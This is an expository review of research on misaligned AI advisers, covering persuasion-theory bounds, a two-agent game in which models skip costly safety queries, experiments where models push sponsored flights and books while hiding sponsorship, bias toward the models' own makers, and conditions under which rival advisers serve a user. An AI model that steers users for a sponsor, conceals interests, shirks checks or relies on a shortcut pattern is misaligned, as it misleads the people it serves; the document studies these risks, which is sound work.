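How much a user can expect from one misaligned adviser depends on the problem. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) derives limits for a class of problems. The state is a list of *n* facts, each either 0 or 1. The user guesses every fact and scores a point for each correct guess. The model observes all the facts, and its objective is to maximize the number of 1s she guesses, whatever the truth. An example is a buyer who asks a car dealer's model which of *n* parts are sound. The user and the model start from the same prior, and the model's rule is fixed and known.

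Let *R*₀ be the score she expects if she guesses from the prior alone. When the model uses a rule that is best for its own objective, her expected score is at most

(*n* + *R*₀)/2.

A fully aligned model would tell her everything, and she would score *n*. The misaligned model therefore gives her at most half the improvement an aligned one would. Since she can expect to guess at least half right without help, the formula also implies that her score is at most 1.5 times *R*₀.

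The proof is short if every fact is more likely to be 0 than 1. Let *P* be the expected number of 1s in the list. With no advice the user guesses 0 throughout, so *R*₀ = *n* − *P*. For each fact, give the user a point if she guesses correctly and the model a point if she guesses 1. These total at most 1 point if the fact is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1. Over the whole list, their expected scores therefore add up to at most *n* + *P*, so each point the model expects above *P* lowers the user's highest possible expected score by one.

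The model can always secure at least 1.5*P*. It draws a decoy list at random from the prior and tells the user that the truth is one of two lists, without saying which. Wherever at least one list has a 1, the probability of a 1 is at least one half, so she guesses 1. For a fact that is 1 with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p* − *p*², which is at least 1.5*p* when *p* is no more than one half. This leaves her at most *n* + *P* − 1.5*P* = *n* − *P*/2, which is halfway between *R*₀ and *n*.

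She often gets less. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the model can apply the prosecutor's method to each one separately. If there is a single fact, which is 1 with probability 0.3, the model's best rule is the prosecutor's. Correlation between facts helps her, since a message designed to mislead her about one fact may reveal another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six facts where she expects 3.1 correct guesses alone and 3.9 with the model's advice, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. It is an open problem whether any prior allows a larger factor, up to 1.5.

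These results set an upper bound on how useful the adviser can be, while the lower bound is still *R*₀. The upper bound also depends on the user's accuracy not being one of the model's aims. In the doctor's table, member 1 provides 80 per cent of the improvement that an aligned model would, because its sponsor also cares about the patient.

### Members that leave the checking to others

A strategic member may also fail to find things out in the first place. Suppose the doctor asks two models to check each other's treatment plans. Checking takes computing time, which costs a member's provider money, while the whole committee gets the credit for a safe prescription. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when an action is costly to the person who takes it and hard for others to observe. In Holmström's 1982 model of teams, a member who receives only a share of the team's output may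 skip work that would add more to that output than it costs, because the member's share of the gain can be smaller than the cost.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a text game for two agents. Each agent has a case with several options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query. An agent that queries loses 0.10 and gives up a simple question of its own, worth 0.35 for a correct answer. It can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board, after which each agent picks an option for its own case. A correct pick earns 0.15, and a further 0.50 depends on both picks being correct.

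If both agents query, warn and choose correctly, each gets 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55, where 0.10 is the deduction for querying. If both answer their own questions instead and then pick the unsafe option, each gets 0.35. An agent that skips the query while its partner makes one gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, because it still benefits from the partner's warning. An agent that expects its partner to query therefore does better by querying too. Once the deduction exceeds 0.15, each agent does better by leaving the query to its partner, although until the deduction reaches 0.30, both still get more when they both query than when neither does.

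At the basic settings, a team with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agents succeeded in every episode. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 77.8 per cent of episodes, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2 per cent and Fable 5 in none. Eleven of the fourteen open-weight models succeeded in at most 1.2 per cent, while agents that chose valid moves at random succeeded in 11.7 per cent. Much of this failure had nothing to do with incentives. Gemma-2-2B made 78 per cent of the possible queries but passed on the information only 9 per cent of the time, and most of Mistral NeMo's outputs were in an invalid format.

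The response to cost is better evidence of moral hazard. GPT-5.6 Sol's query rate fell from 98.9 per cent at a cost of 0.15 to 4.4 per cent at 0.40. In a further experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the model under test made a query and failed if it didn't, then varied the model's share of the team's reward. The full team reward is 1, so a model with share *α* gains *α* from a query and loses 0.35 plus the query's cost. At a cost of 0.10, a query raises the model's own reward only if *α* is above 0.45. Across the whole range of costs, three models switched between skipping and querying close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a query that would have lost it 0.05 and always made one that would have gained it 0.05.

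Some models did more checking than their own payoff justified. Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where querying reduced its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, though both could correctly identify the action with the higher payoff. In their written reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. But Fable 5 cooperated less reliably in the original game, where it queried only 26.7 per cent of the time.

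One remedy Malenfant tried was fine-tuning on scripted examples of the whole sequence, which raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent. The same training taught the smaller Qwen3-0.6B to query, but its success rate stayed below 1 per cent because little of the information reached the other agent. Another remedy was GEPA, a prompt optimiser that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. It raised Muse Spark 1.1's success from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the model almost stopped querying. In the original game the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompts included an instruction to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

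His own method, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no visible pattern solves them all. It rewards a query only if querying beats the best alternative in every version. With prompts from CREDIT, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 queried and succeeded every time under all three arrangements of the unsafe option. OLMo-7B also improved, reaching 42.2 per cent on the original arrangement, compared with 2.9 per cent with GEPA.

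A user who rewards a committee only for correct results could therefore end up with members that have stopped checking and rely on a pattern that happens to hold. The experiment does not show that members of real committees shirk in this way, because the models were following payoffs stated in the task. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, in which promising models their preferred outcomes did not improve performance, suggest that stated payoffs can differ from a model's real motives.

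### Sponsored recommendations

The theory assumes that providers use their models to serve their own interests. Most of the evidence on advertising comes from simulations in which researchers act as the provider and measure whether a model complies.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to users who seemed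 well off 64 per cent of the time, and to poorer users 49 per cent.

The models seldom said anything false about the flights. More often they left out information, such as the sponsorship, which GPT-5.1 failed to disclose in 89 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98 per cent.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants tried to name the books the system had promoted.

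| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

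Moving from search to chat made little difference, but telling the model to persuade made a large one. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with labels was not statistically significant. Lying again played a small part, with outright fabrications only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly.

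Unlike the judge, most of these readers did not know they were dealing with an interested party. Those who saw the warning did know, but they did not know how the model selected what to tell them, and a label does not supply the missing facts about the other books. It is unclear how much the steering harmed them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average, and participants in all conditions were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

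There is some evidence that asking for facts helps. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in every model. The request did not address the case where the sponsored product was itself harmful.

None of these experiments shows what live products do. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, but selling advertisements is different from instructing a model to slant its answers, and only an audit of the live service could show whether a provider gives such instructions.

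### Favouring the company that made the model

Researchers can more easily test whether models protect their makers, because they can question the released models without instructing them to be loyal. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and their statistical model accounted for some stories being worse than others and some models being kinder in general.

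They measured partiality on a scale where 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about all others. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, and all four are very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no significant effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. A user would hardly notice differences of this size in a single conversation. At the four companies with an effect, the newest models were the least partial. This may reflect real improvement or a better ability to recognise a test.

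The study cannot establish why the bias exists. A company may have trained it in deliberately, or it may be a by-product of training on text written by the company's own employees. Finke and Casper also consider that a model could have developed the goal by itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured the company associated with whatever identity researchers assigned them, even when that identity and the company were both fictional. Telling a model who made it may therefore produce some loyalty, even if the provider did not intend it.

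The bias also does not appear in every kind of answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company was tagged in the post they were responding to. Tagging OpenAI did not change the forecasts of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and tagging Google lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast by about 4 per cent.

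### Political steering

There is less evidence on politics. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) warns that a model might slant its political answers towards a party that has paid the provider, or towards its owners' views. The warning is about incentives, and the essay does not claim to have measured such a slant.

According to Finke and Casper, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, stated that a change to Grok's system prompt had targeted sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. His statement confirms that the instruction existed, but not who was behind it or how much it changed what users read.

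Finke and Casper also cite a study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that differences between models' political answers partly match the ideologies of the companies that built them. This doesn't prove intent, because a company that trains mainly on texts from its own country and hires local people to rate the answers could produce the same match without trying to persuade anyone.

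## When does rivalry between misaligned models serve the user?

Yachbes and Tardos studied a single misaligned adviser, which faces no competition. A user may do better with two misaligned advisers that have different goals, because each can gain by revealing information that the other has reason to hide. Collina and colleagues identify a condition under which this rivalry gives the user about as much as a fully aligned model would. Their example of a trial with two lawyers shows how this works and why listening to both sides is not enough.

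### Two lawyers and one judge

A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor and the defender know the truth, but the judge does not. Each lawyer wants a particular verdict, but values it more when it is just.

| Verdict and truth | Prosecutor | Defender | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
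| Acquits an innocent defendant | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. With no advice she convicts everybody, which gives her 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 on average, while acquitting everybody would give her 4/3. If she knew the truth, she would get 2 every time, so 2 is her first-best utility.

As in one-sender persuasion, each lawyer fixes in advance what he will reveal, and the judge knows his rule. Suppose first that each lawyer plans as if he were the only one speaking to her. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already convicts everybody. The defender says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and about half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", she considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and she acquits in a tie.

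Of every 300 defendants, 200 are guilty. The judge now convicts 100 of them and acquits the other 100, along with the 100 who are innocent. Her average utility is (100 × 2 + 100 × 1 + 100 × 2)/300 = 5/3, the same as she gets with no advice, even though she heard both sides and drew the correct inference from everything they said.

This pair of rules is not an equilibrium, however. The prosecutor's average utility is 2/3, because the judge convicts just 100 guilty defendants out of 300. If he revealed the truth about every defendant, she would convict all 200 guilty ones, and his average would rise to 4/3. The defender could not prevent this, since a judge who knows the truth will ignore his statements. The defender's average would fall from 1 to 2/3, and the judge's would rise to 2.

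The prosecutor could do even better against the defender's rule than by revealing everything. He could reveal the innocence of one innocent defendant in a hundred and say nothing about anyone else. His silence would then make guilt slightly more likely than innocence, breaking the judge's tie, and she would convict almost everybody. The prosecutor would get about 1.66, and the judge would get 1.67, hardly more than before. But the defender would get almost nothing, and he could raise his average to 2/3 by revealing everything himself.

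So a single round of replies is not guaranteed to help the judge. She benefits instead because either lawyer can always reveal everything. In any equilibrium, the prosecutor must get at least 4/3 and the defender at least 2/3, because otherwise one of them would switch to full disclosure. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so she gets at least 2. That is also the most she can get, so she reaches the right verdict every time in every equilibrium.

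### The convex hull condition

The argument worked because the lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. Collina and colleagues generalise this to any number of members and allow for some error. Let *u(a,y)* be the user's utility when she takes action *a* in state *y*, and *Uᵢ(a,y)* the utility of member *i*. The condition is that there are non-negative weights *wᵢ* that sum to one, a constant *c* and an error *ε* such that, for every action and every state,

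| Σ *wᵢUᵢ(a,y)* + *c* − *u(a,y)* | ≤ *ε*.

The convex hull of the members' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition requires that some weighted average, plus a constant, comes within *ε* of the user's utility function. No single member's utility function has to be close to hers. The weights sum to one only as a convention about scale. Weighting each lawyer by one half gives half the judge's utility in every row, which represents the same preferences as the judge's full utility.

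The three drug sponsors satisfy the condition exactly. For a patient of type A, drug 1 is worth 1.0 to member 1, including its bonus of 0.3, and 0.7 to each of the others, an average of 0.8. Drug 2 is worth 0.8 to member 2 and 0.5 to each of the others, an average of 0.6, and drug 3 also averages 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from each average leaves 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the doctor's own utilities. The same holds for the other patient types, because each drug has exactly one sponsor, so its average always includes one third of a bonus. The weights are therefore one third each, *c* is −0.1 and *ε* is 0.

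### The order of moves

Before a case arises, the members again commit to their conversation rules, and the user decides how she will use the members. She may notice something they cannot see, such as how the patient looks. The members all observe the same further information, such as the patient's record. The user talks to each member privately for a fixed number of rounds and can use one member's answer to question another.

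The aligned benchmark is the utility the user would get from one model that shared her utility function exactly and had the same limits on its messages. The ideal rule is the conversation rule that this model would choose. Besides the convex hull condition, the theorem requires that when one member switches to the ideal rule and the others keep their own, the resulting actions and states occur with the same probabilities whichever member switches.

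This second condition holds whenever the ideal rule lets the user learn her best action, because she will then take that action whichever model tells her about it. This is the case, for example, when a model's messages can convey everything it has observed. But the condition can fail if messages are too short. Suppose the doctor has two models that can each answer only yes or no. The most useful single answer tells her whether the patient is of type B, which gives her 0.67 on average. Suppose member 1 gives this answer and member 2 tells her whether the patient is of type C, so that together they reveal the type. Member 1 is already following the ideal rule, and if member 2 switched to it too, the doctor could no longer tell type A from type C.

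### Why every equilibrium is good for the user

Under these two conditions, the user's expected utility in every equilibrium is at least *V* − 2*ε*, where *V* is the aligned benchmark. To prove this theorem, take any equilibrium and let E_N be the average over its outcomes and E_D the average over the outcomes after one member has switched to the ideal rule.

1. After the switch, the user could ignore all the other members and treat the one that switched as her only adviser. Her best response must be at least as good as that, so E_D[*u*] ≥ *V*.
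2. In an equilibrium no member can gain by switching. So E_D[*Uᵢ*] ≤ E_N[*Uᵢ*] for every member *i*.
3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the member's weight and add them up: E_D[Σ *wᵢUᵢ*] ≤ E_N[Σ *wᵢUᵢ*].
4. By the convex hull condition, Σ *wᵢUᵢ* is always within *ε* of *u* − *c*. The left side is therefore at least E_D[*u*] − *c* − *ε*, which by step 1 is at least *V* − *c* − *ε*. The right side is at most E_N[*u*] − *c* + *ε*.
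5. It follows that *V* − *c* − *ε* ≤ E_N[*u*] − *c* + *ε*. The constant cancels, and E_N[*u*] ≥ *V* − 2*ε*.

Step 3 depends on both conditions. If a weight were negative, multiplying by it would reverse the inequality. If the outcome depended on which member switched, the left side would be a sum of averages over different outcomes, and we could not compare it with the user's utility in step 4. The error counts twice because it can both understate the value of the switch to the user and overstate the value of the equilibrium.

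For the doctor, *V* is 0.70 and *ε* is 0, so she gets 0.70 in every equilibrium, although no sponsor would give her more than 0.67 if it were her only adviser.

When at least two members can reveal everything, a good equilibrium always exists. If two members both do so, neither can change the outcome alone, so neither has a reason to change its rule. This holds even if both have the same aims and would prefer to keep the user uninformed. The theorem matters because it covers every equilibrium and shows that none are bad under the convex hull condition.

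The weights appear in the proof, but the user does not need to know them because she never uses them to combine anything. She also does not need to know the members' utility functions, as long as she knows their conversation rules and draws the correct inferences from what they tell her. If she pooled the models' output distributions instead, she would have to choose the weights herself, and a poor choice would give her a poor model.

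If member 3 leaves the doctor's committee, drug 3 has no sponsor, and the best weighted average of the other two members' utilities matches the doctor's only to within an error of 0.075. The theorem then guarantees her only 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, barely more than the 0.53 she gets without advice.

Yet she still gets 0.70 in every equilibrium. A weighted average that puts one quarter on member 1 and three quarters on member 2 shows why. For type A, it is 0.775 for drug 1 and 0.725 for drug 2. For type B, drug 2 has by far the highest average. For type C, it is 0.70 for drug 3 and 0.675 for drug 1. The doctor's best drug comes first for every type, so full disclosure gives the highest possible weighted average, and any other prescription lowers it. By step 3, no equilibrium can have a lower average than full disclosure, so the doctor must prescribe the best drug for each patient, even if she has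 never thought of these weights. The same calculation works for any two of the three sponsors. So the convex hull condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a large *ε* does not by itself show that the user will do badly.

The theorem also does not establish whether providers would reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the game is highly complex and that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler settings. Because an equilibrium rules out only changes by one member at a time, the theorem does not protect the user from members that change their rules together.

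### What the members would all agree to

The convex hull condition can also be stated without weights. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a society that, like each of its members, ranks lotteries by expected utility. If the society prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Here the models on the committee are the members, and the user is the society.

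A lottery here assigns a probability to each pair of action and state. Suppose there are finitely many pairs and *ε* is 0. Then the user's utility function is a non-negative combination of the members' utility functions plus a constant if and only if she likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does. This condition means that the members can never all accept a change that makes her worse off.

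If the user's utility is a weighted sum of the models' utilities, with no negative weights, then a change that lowers none of the models' utilities cannot lower hers.

The other direction follows from Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. If every list of numbers *d* that satisfies a set of linear inequalities also satisfies a further one, then the further inequality is a non-negative combination of those in the set. Here *d* lists the change in each pair's probability when one lottery replaces another, so member *i* gains Σ *Uᵢd* and the user gains Σ *ud*. The inequalities in the set require that no member loses, and the further one requires that the user does not lose. The entries of *d* must also sum to zero, because probabilities sum to one, and this adds a constant *c*, which can have either sign and is the same for every pair. The result is *u* = Σ *λᵢUᵢ* + *c*, with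 no *λᵢ* below zero. If the *λᵢ* do not sum to one, rescaling the user's utility makes them do so.

Some such changes don't threaten the user. A conversation rule can affect what she does but not how often each state occurs, so only lotteries with the same state probabilities matter in the game. The proof of the theorem still works if *c* differs from state to state. For example, a drug maker that profits when more people fall ill is no worse a member for that reason, because nothing it tells the doctor will change how many people fall ill.

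A bias that all members share breaks the condition. Suppose a second prosecutor, with the same utilities as the first, takes the defender's place in the trial. Any weighted average of their utility functions is the prosecutor's own, which favours convicting the innocent. If both reveal nothing, the judge convicts everybody and each prosecutor gets 5/3, the most he could get. Neither can gain by changing his rule, so this is an equilibrium, and the judge gets only what she would get with no advice. A legislator who asks several companies' models whether to regulate AI companies more strictly could be in the same position.

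Shared biases can be harder to spot when the members are also rivals. Collina and colleagues describe the misaligned parts of the drug companies' aims as zero-sum, since each drug has one manufacturer. That is true only if the doctor always prescribes something. Suppose she can also send patients home without a drug, and for some patients this is worth 0.55 while each drug is worth 0.50. Each member gets a bonus of 0.30 when she prescribes its own drug, so it prefers that drug to no drug, but no drug to a rival's. No single drug therefore has the support of all three. But a drug picked at random is worth 0.60 to every member, because each has a one-in-three chance of the bonus. All three prefer this lottery to sending the patient home, while the doctor would rather send the patient home. No choice of weights can correct this, because every company gains from some prescription and none gains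 when the doctor prescribes nothing. The smallest possible error is 0.05, so the guarantee falls to 0.10 below the aligned benchmark.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's utility function and miss it at random. If the errors are independent and average out to zero for every action and state, they tend to cancel in the average of many models. With |*A*| actions and |*Y*| states, equal weights keep the error within *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of models exceeds

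(ln(2|*A*||*Y*|) − ln *δ*) / (2*ε*²).

With three drugs and three types, the doctor needs 295 models by this formula to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. Even then the theorem guarantees her only 0.50, less than she gets on her own. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 1,178 models and raises the guarantee to 0.60. Fewer models may well be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case and unequal weights can fit better than equal ones. The assumption about the errors is a more serious problem. If the developers all err in the same direction, perhaps because they train on similar data, adding models brings the average closer to the wrong utility function.

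### Rivals who might be on the user's side

Economists had found other conditions under which competing advisers reveal everything the user needs. In Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, the user sees all the advisers' rules and then hears from only one adviser. The advisers are uncertain about one another's aims, and there is always some chance that an adviser's favourite action is also the user's.

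In one of their examples, a policymaker must decide whether to implement a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. She can consult either of two experts, who both know which it is. Each expert shares her aims with a small probability *p*, and otherwise wants the policy implemented even if it is harmful. If *p* is zero, both experts can recommend implementation every time, and she is right only half the time. If *p* is above zero, however small, she makes the right decision every time in every equilibrium.

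This is because each expert can win the policymaker over by offering to disclose more than the other. Suppose the expert she would choose has a rule that hides something from her. The other expert can copy that rule and disclose a little more, but only in cases where he shares her aims. Both he and the policymaker prefer the amended rule, so she consults him instead. A rival can improve on any rule in this way unless the rule always tells her the right action.

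The sudden jump at *p* = 0 is a reason for caution. If *p* is one in a million, the two experts' interests coincide in almost every case, so neither gains much from being the one she consults. A provider might then not bother to retrain its model, even if retraining cost little.

Neither assumption implies the other, although Collina and colleagues describe theirs as arguably more general because it doesn't require uncertainty about the members' aims or any chance that one of them is aligned. In the policy example, when both experts want implementation regardless, every weighted average of their utilities also favors implementation regardless, so the convex hull condition fails. In the drug example, everybody knows that member 2 prefers drug 2 for patients of type A, so there is no chance that it shares the doctor's preference for drug 1, and Gradwohl and colleagues' assumption fails.

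### Rivals who are exact opponents

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies advisers who compete so that whatever one gains, the others lose. Suppose a politician wants to pass a climate bill only if climate change is a serious threat. An environmental lobbyist wants the bill to pass whether or not the threat is real, and an industry lobbyist wants it to fail either way. No weighted average of the lobbyists' utilities depends on the threat, so none can come close to the politician's utility. The convex hull condition fails badly, but the politician still learns the truth in every equilibrium.

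Each lobbyist can secure what he would get under full disclosure by revealing everything himself. Since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in an equilibrium. If the industry lobbyist commissions a report that sometimes leaves the politician in doubt, the environmental lobbyist can respond with a study that always comes out positive if the threat is real and only rarely if it is not. If false positives are rare enough, a positive result will persuade her despite any doubt the report has left. The bill then passes whenever the threat is real, and occasionally when it is not, so the environmental lobbyist does better than under full disclosure. That cannot happen in an equilibrium, so no equilibrium can leave the politician in doubt.

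This argument uses a partly informative study, whereas the proof for the convex hull condition uses only a switch to the ideal rule. It also assumes that the lobbyists' studies are independent of each other once the truth is fixed, though Ravindran and Cui show that the result also holds if the lobbyists can coordinate their studies. Only some of the advisers need to be exact opponents, whatever the others want.

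The general result requires the advisers' utilities to be "globally nonlinear", meaning that for any two states, at least one adviser cares how much the user learns about which of them is true. Collina and colleagues object that this can hold only if the user has a different best action in every state, which is impossible when there are more states than actions. The objection is correct if the aim is to reveal the state completely, but a user does not usually need that. A doctor, for example, does not need to know a patient's eye colour if it makes no difference to the prescription. Ravindran and Cui add that a user who chooses from a finite set of actions learns enough to take her best one, except in special cases, such as when an adviser is indifferent between two actions.

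Direct opposition is the more restrictive assumption for a committee of AI models. The drug sponsors are not exact opponents, because they all gain when the patient benefits, and neither are the two lawyers, because both care whether the verdict is just. The convex hull condition allows such common aims if the user shares them, and requires only the parts of the members' aims that she does not share to cancel out.

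Outside these special cases, more competition can give the user either more or less information, as *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows. The paper identifies the exact condition on the signals available to each adviser under which competition reveals at least as much as collusion would, whatever the advisers want. This guarantee is much weaker than the aligned benchmark. Two colluding prosecutors would tell the judge nothing, so two competing prosecutors could meet the guarantee and also tell her nothing.

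The results that guarantee full disclosure assume that each adviser can reveal everything the user needs. Ravindran and Cui contrast their model with earlier ones by Boleslavsky and Cotton (2018) and by Au and Kawai (2020). In those models, each sender can reveal only its own part of the state, and the only equilibrium leaves some of the state hidden. A committee could face the same problem if each drug company's model had data only from trials of its own drug. No member could then reveal the best prescription alone, so none could make the switch to full disclosure on which the theorem depends.

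## Should the user consult every member or choose one?

Under the guarantee in the previous section, the user can consult every member, but the outcome must be the same whichever member switches to the ideal rule. This condition holds if she learns from the ideal rule exactly which action is best, but it can fail if she learns this only approximately. Collina and colleagues give two ways around the problem. She can still consult every member but commit to choosing her actions less sharply, or she can evaluate all the members in advance and use only the best one.

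### Why a small error can matter

Suppose drugs 1 and 2 are almost equally good for a patient, and either member 1 or member 2 might switch to a rule that tells the doctor nearly everything. Her final estimates will depend slightly on which one switched, because the other is still sending its old messages. She prescribes drug 1 if she estimates the benefits at 0.501 and 0.499, and drug 2 if those numbers are reversed. The choice hardly matters to her, but each sponsor has a bonus of 0.3 at stake. The earlier proof added up the members' gains and losses on the assumption that they all faced the same outcome, but here the outcome can depend on which member switched.

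Quantal response removes this jump. It is a model of imperfect decision-making from behavioural economics in which better actions are more likely but not certain. If *μₐ* is the user's estimate of the expected utility of action *a*, she chooses *a* with probability

*P(a)* = exp(*λμₐ*) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ exp(*λμ_b*) over all actions *b*.

This formula is called a softmax. When *λ* is zero she chooses at random, and as *λ* grows she approaches a best response. At *λ* = 6.9, the change in the doctor's estimates lowers the probability of drug 1 from 50.3 to 49.7 per cent. In general, if each estimate changes by at most *η*, each action's probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2*λη*).

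The drawback is that she sometimes picks a worse action on purpose. Taking logarithms of the formula gives *μₐ* = (ln *P(a)* + ln *Z*)/*λ*, so her expected utility is (ln *Z* − *H*)/*λ*, where *H* = −Σ *P(a)* ln *P(a)* is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how spread out it is. The utility of the best action is at most ln *Z*/*λ*, so she loses at most *H*/*λ* by not always choosing it, which is never more than ln|*A*|/*λ* for |*A*| actions.

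With two actions and *λ* = 6.9, this limit is 0.10, though the largest possible loss is about 0.04. The doctor has three drugs, and even when she knows a patient is type C, she prescribes drug 3 only 66 per cent of the time and drug 1 33 per cent. Over all three types she averages 0.65, less than the 0.67 she would get by relying on member 1 alone and always choosing the best drug. A higher *λ* would reduce this loss but make her more sensitive to small errors again.

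### Smoothing as a commitment

A single adviser can also reveal more to a user who acts less decisively. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies persuasion when the receiver chooses between two actions by quantal response, meaning that she is more likely, but not certain, to take the better one. If the sender cares only about which action she takes, his best disclosure rule reveals less to a more rational receiver.

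For example, if the judge always chooses the better verdict, she convicts when the odds of guilt are even, so the prosecutor designs his investigation to incriminate 43 per cent of innocent defendants. If she instead uses quantal response with *λ* = 6.9, she convicts half of the time at even odds. By the softmax formula, the prosecutor then does best by incriminating only 23 per cent of the innocent, which raises her posterior probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty from 0.50 to 0.65. She reaches the correct verdict 82 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent, even though she now makes random mistakes.

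This works only if the prosecutor expects her to keep to her rule. Once she has heard the evidence, she would rather pick the better verdict, and if he foresees that, he will go back to his old investigation. The user therefore needs a commitment too. In the main example of *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026), two sellers each know the quality of their own product and want to sell it whatever its quality. Before they choose their rules, the buyer publicly commits to a policy, possibly randomized, for how she will act on any belief she might form. For any prior, some policy makes full honesty an equilibrium and gives her the highest possible payoff. Unlike the results of Collina and colleagues, this result does not rule out other equilibria that are worse for her.

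### When agreement means accuracy

Under quantal response, the user no longer has to learn her best action exactly and needs only a good estimate of each action's utility. In the first protocol, she gets these estimates through a simple conversation. In every round she tells each member her current estimates, and an honest member would reply with its estimates of her utility, not its own utility. In an equilibrium the members may not reply honestly, but the proof depends only on what would happen if one of them switched to honest replies.

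Two honest parties who know how each other's estimates arise cannot disagree for long. Each estimate takes the previous one into account and adds new information, so the expected squared error falls by the mean squared difference between the two. If, in every round, the parties differ by more than *ζ* about some action with probability above *δ*, each round removes at least *ζ*²*δ* from the total squared error. That error starts at no more than |*A*|, so the disagreement can last at most |*A*|/(*ζ*²*δ*) rounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves the same bound for parties that are less than fully rational. Collina and colleagues use a bound three times as large.

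But the parties can agree and still both be wrong. Suppose a patient needs drug 1 if two markers match and drug 2 if they differ. The doctor sees one marker and the model sees the other. The markers are independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. After seeing one marker, each party therefore thinks drug 1 has a one-half probability of being right. Their estimates already agree, so exchanging them teaches neither party anything, although the two markers together would show which drug the patient needs.

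The markers are complements, because each is useless without the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, assume the opposite, that the two parties' information consists of substitutes. If one party's information is already known, learning the other's reduces the squared error of a prediction by no more than it otherwise would. For the markers, the reduction is one quarter if the other marker is known and zero if it is not, so the condition fails badly. It is more plausible when both parties see noisy versions of the same thing, such as two readings of one scan. It must also hold after any partial disclosure that narrows down what each party might have seen, a requirement that Frongillo and colleagues call quite strong.

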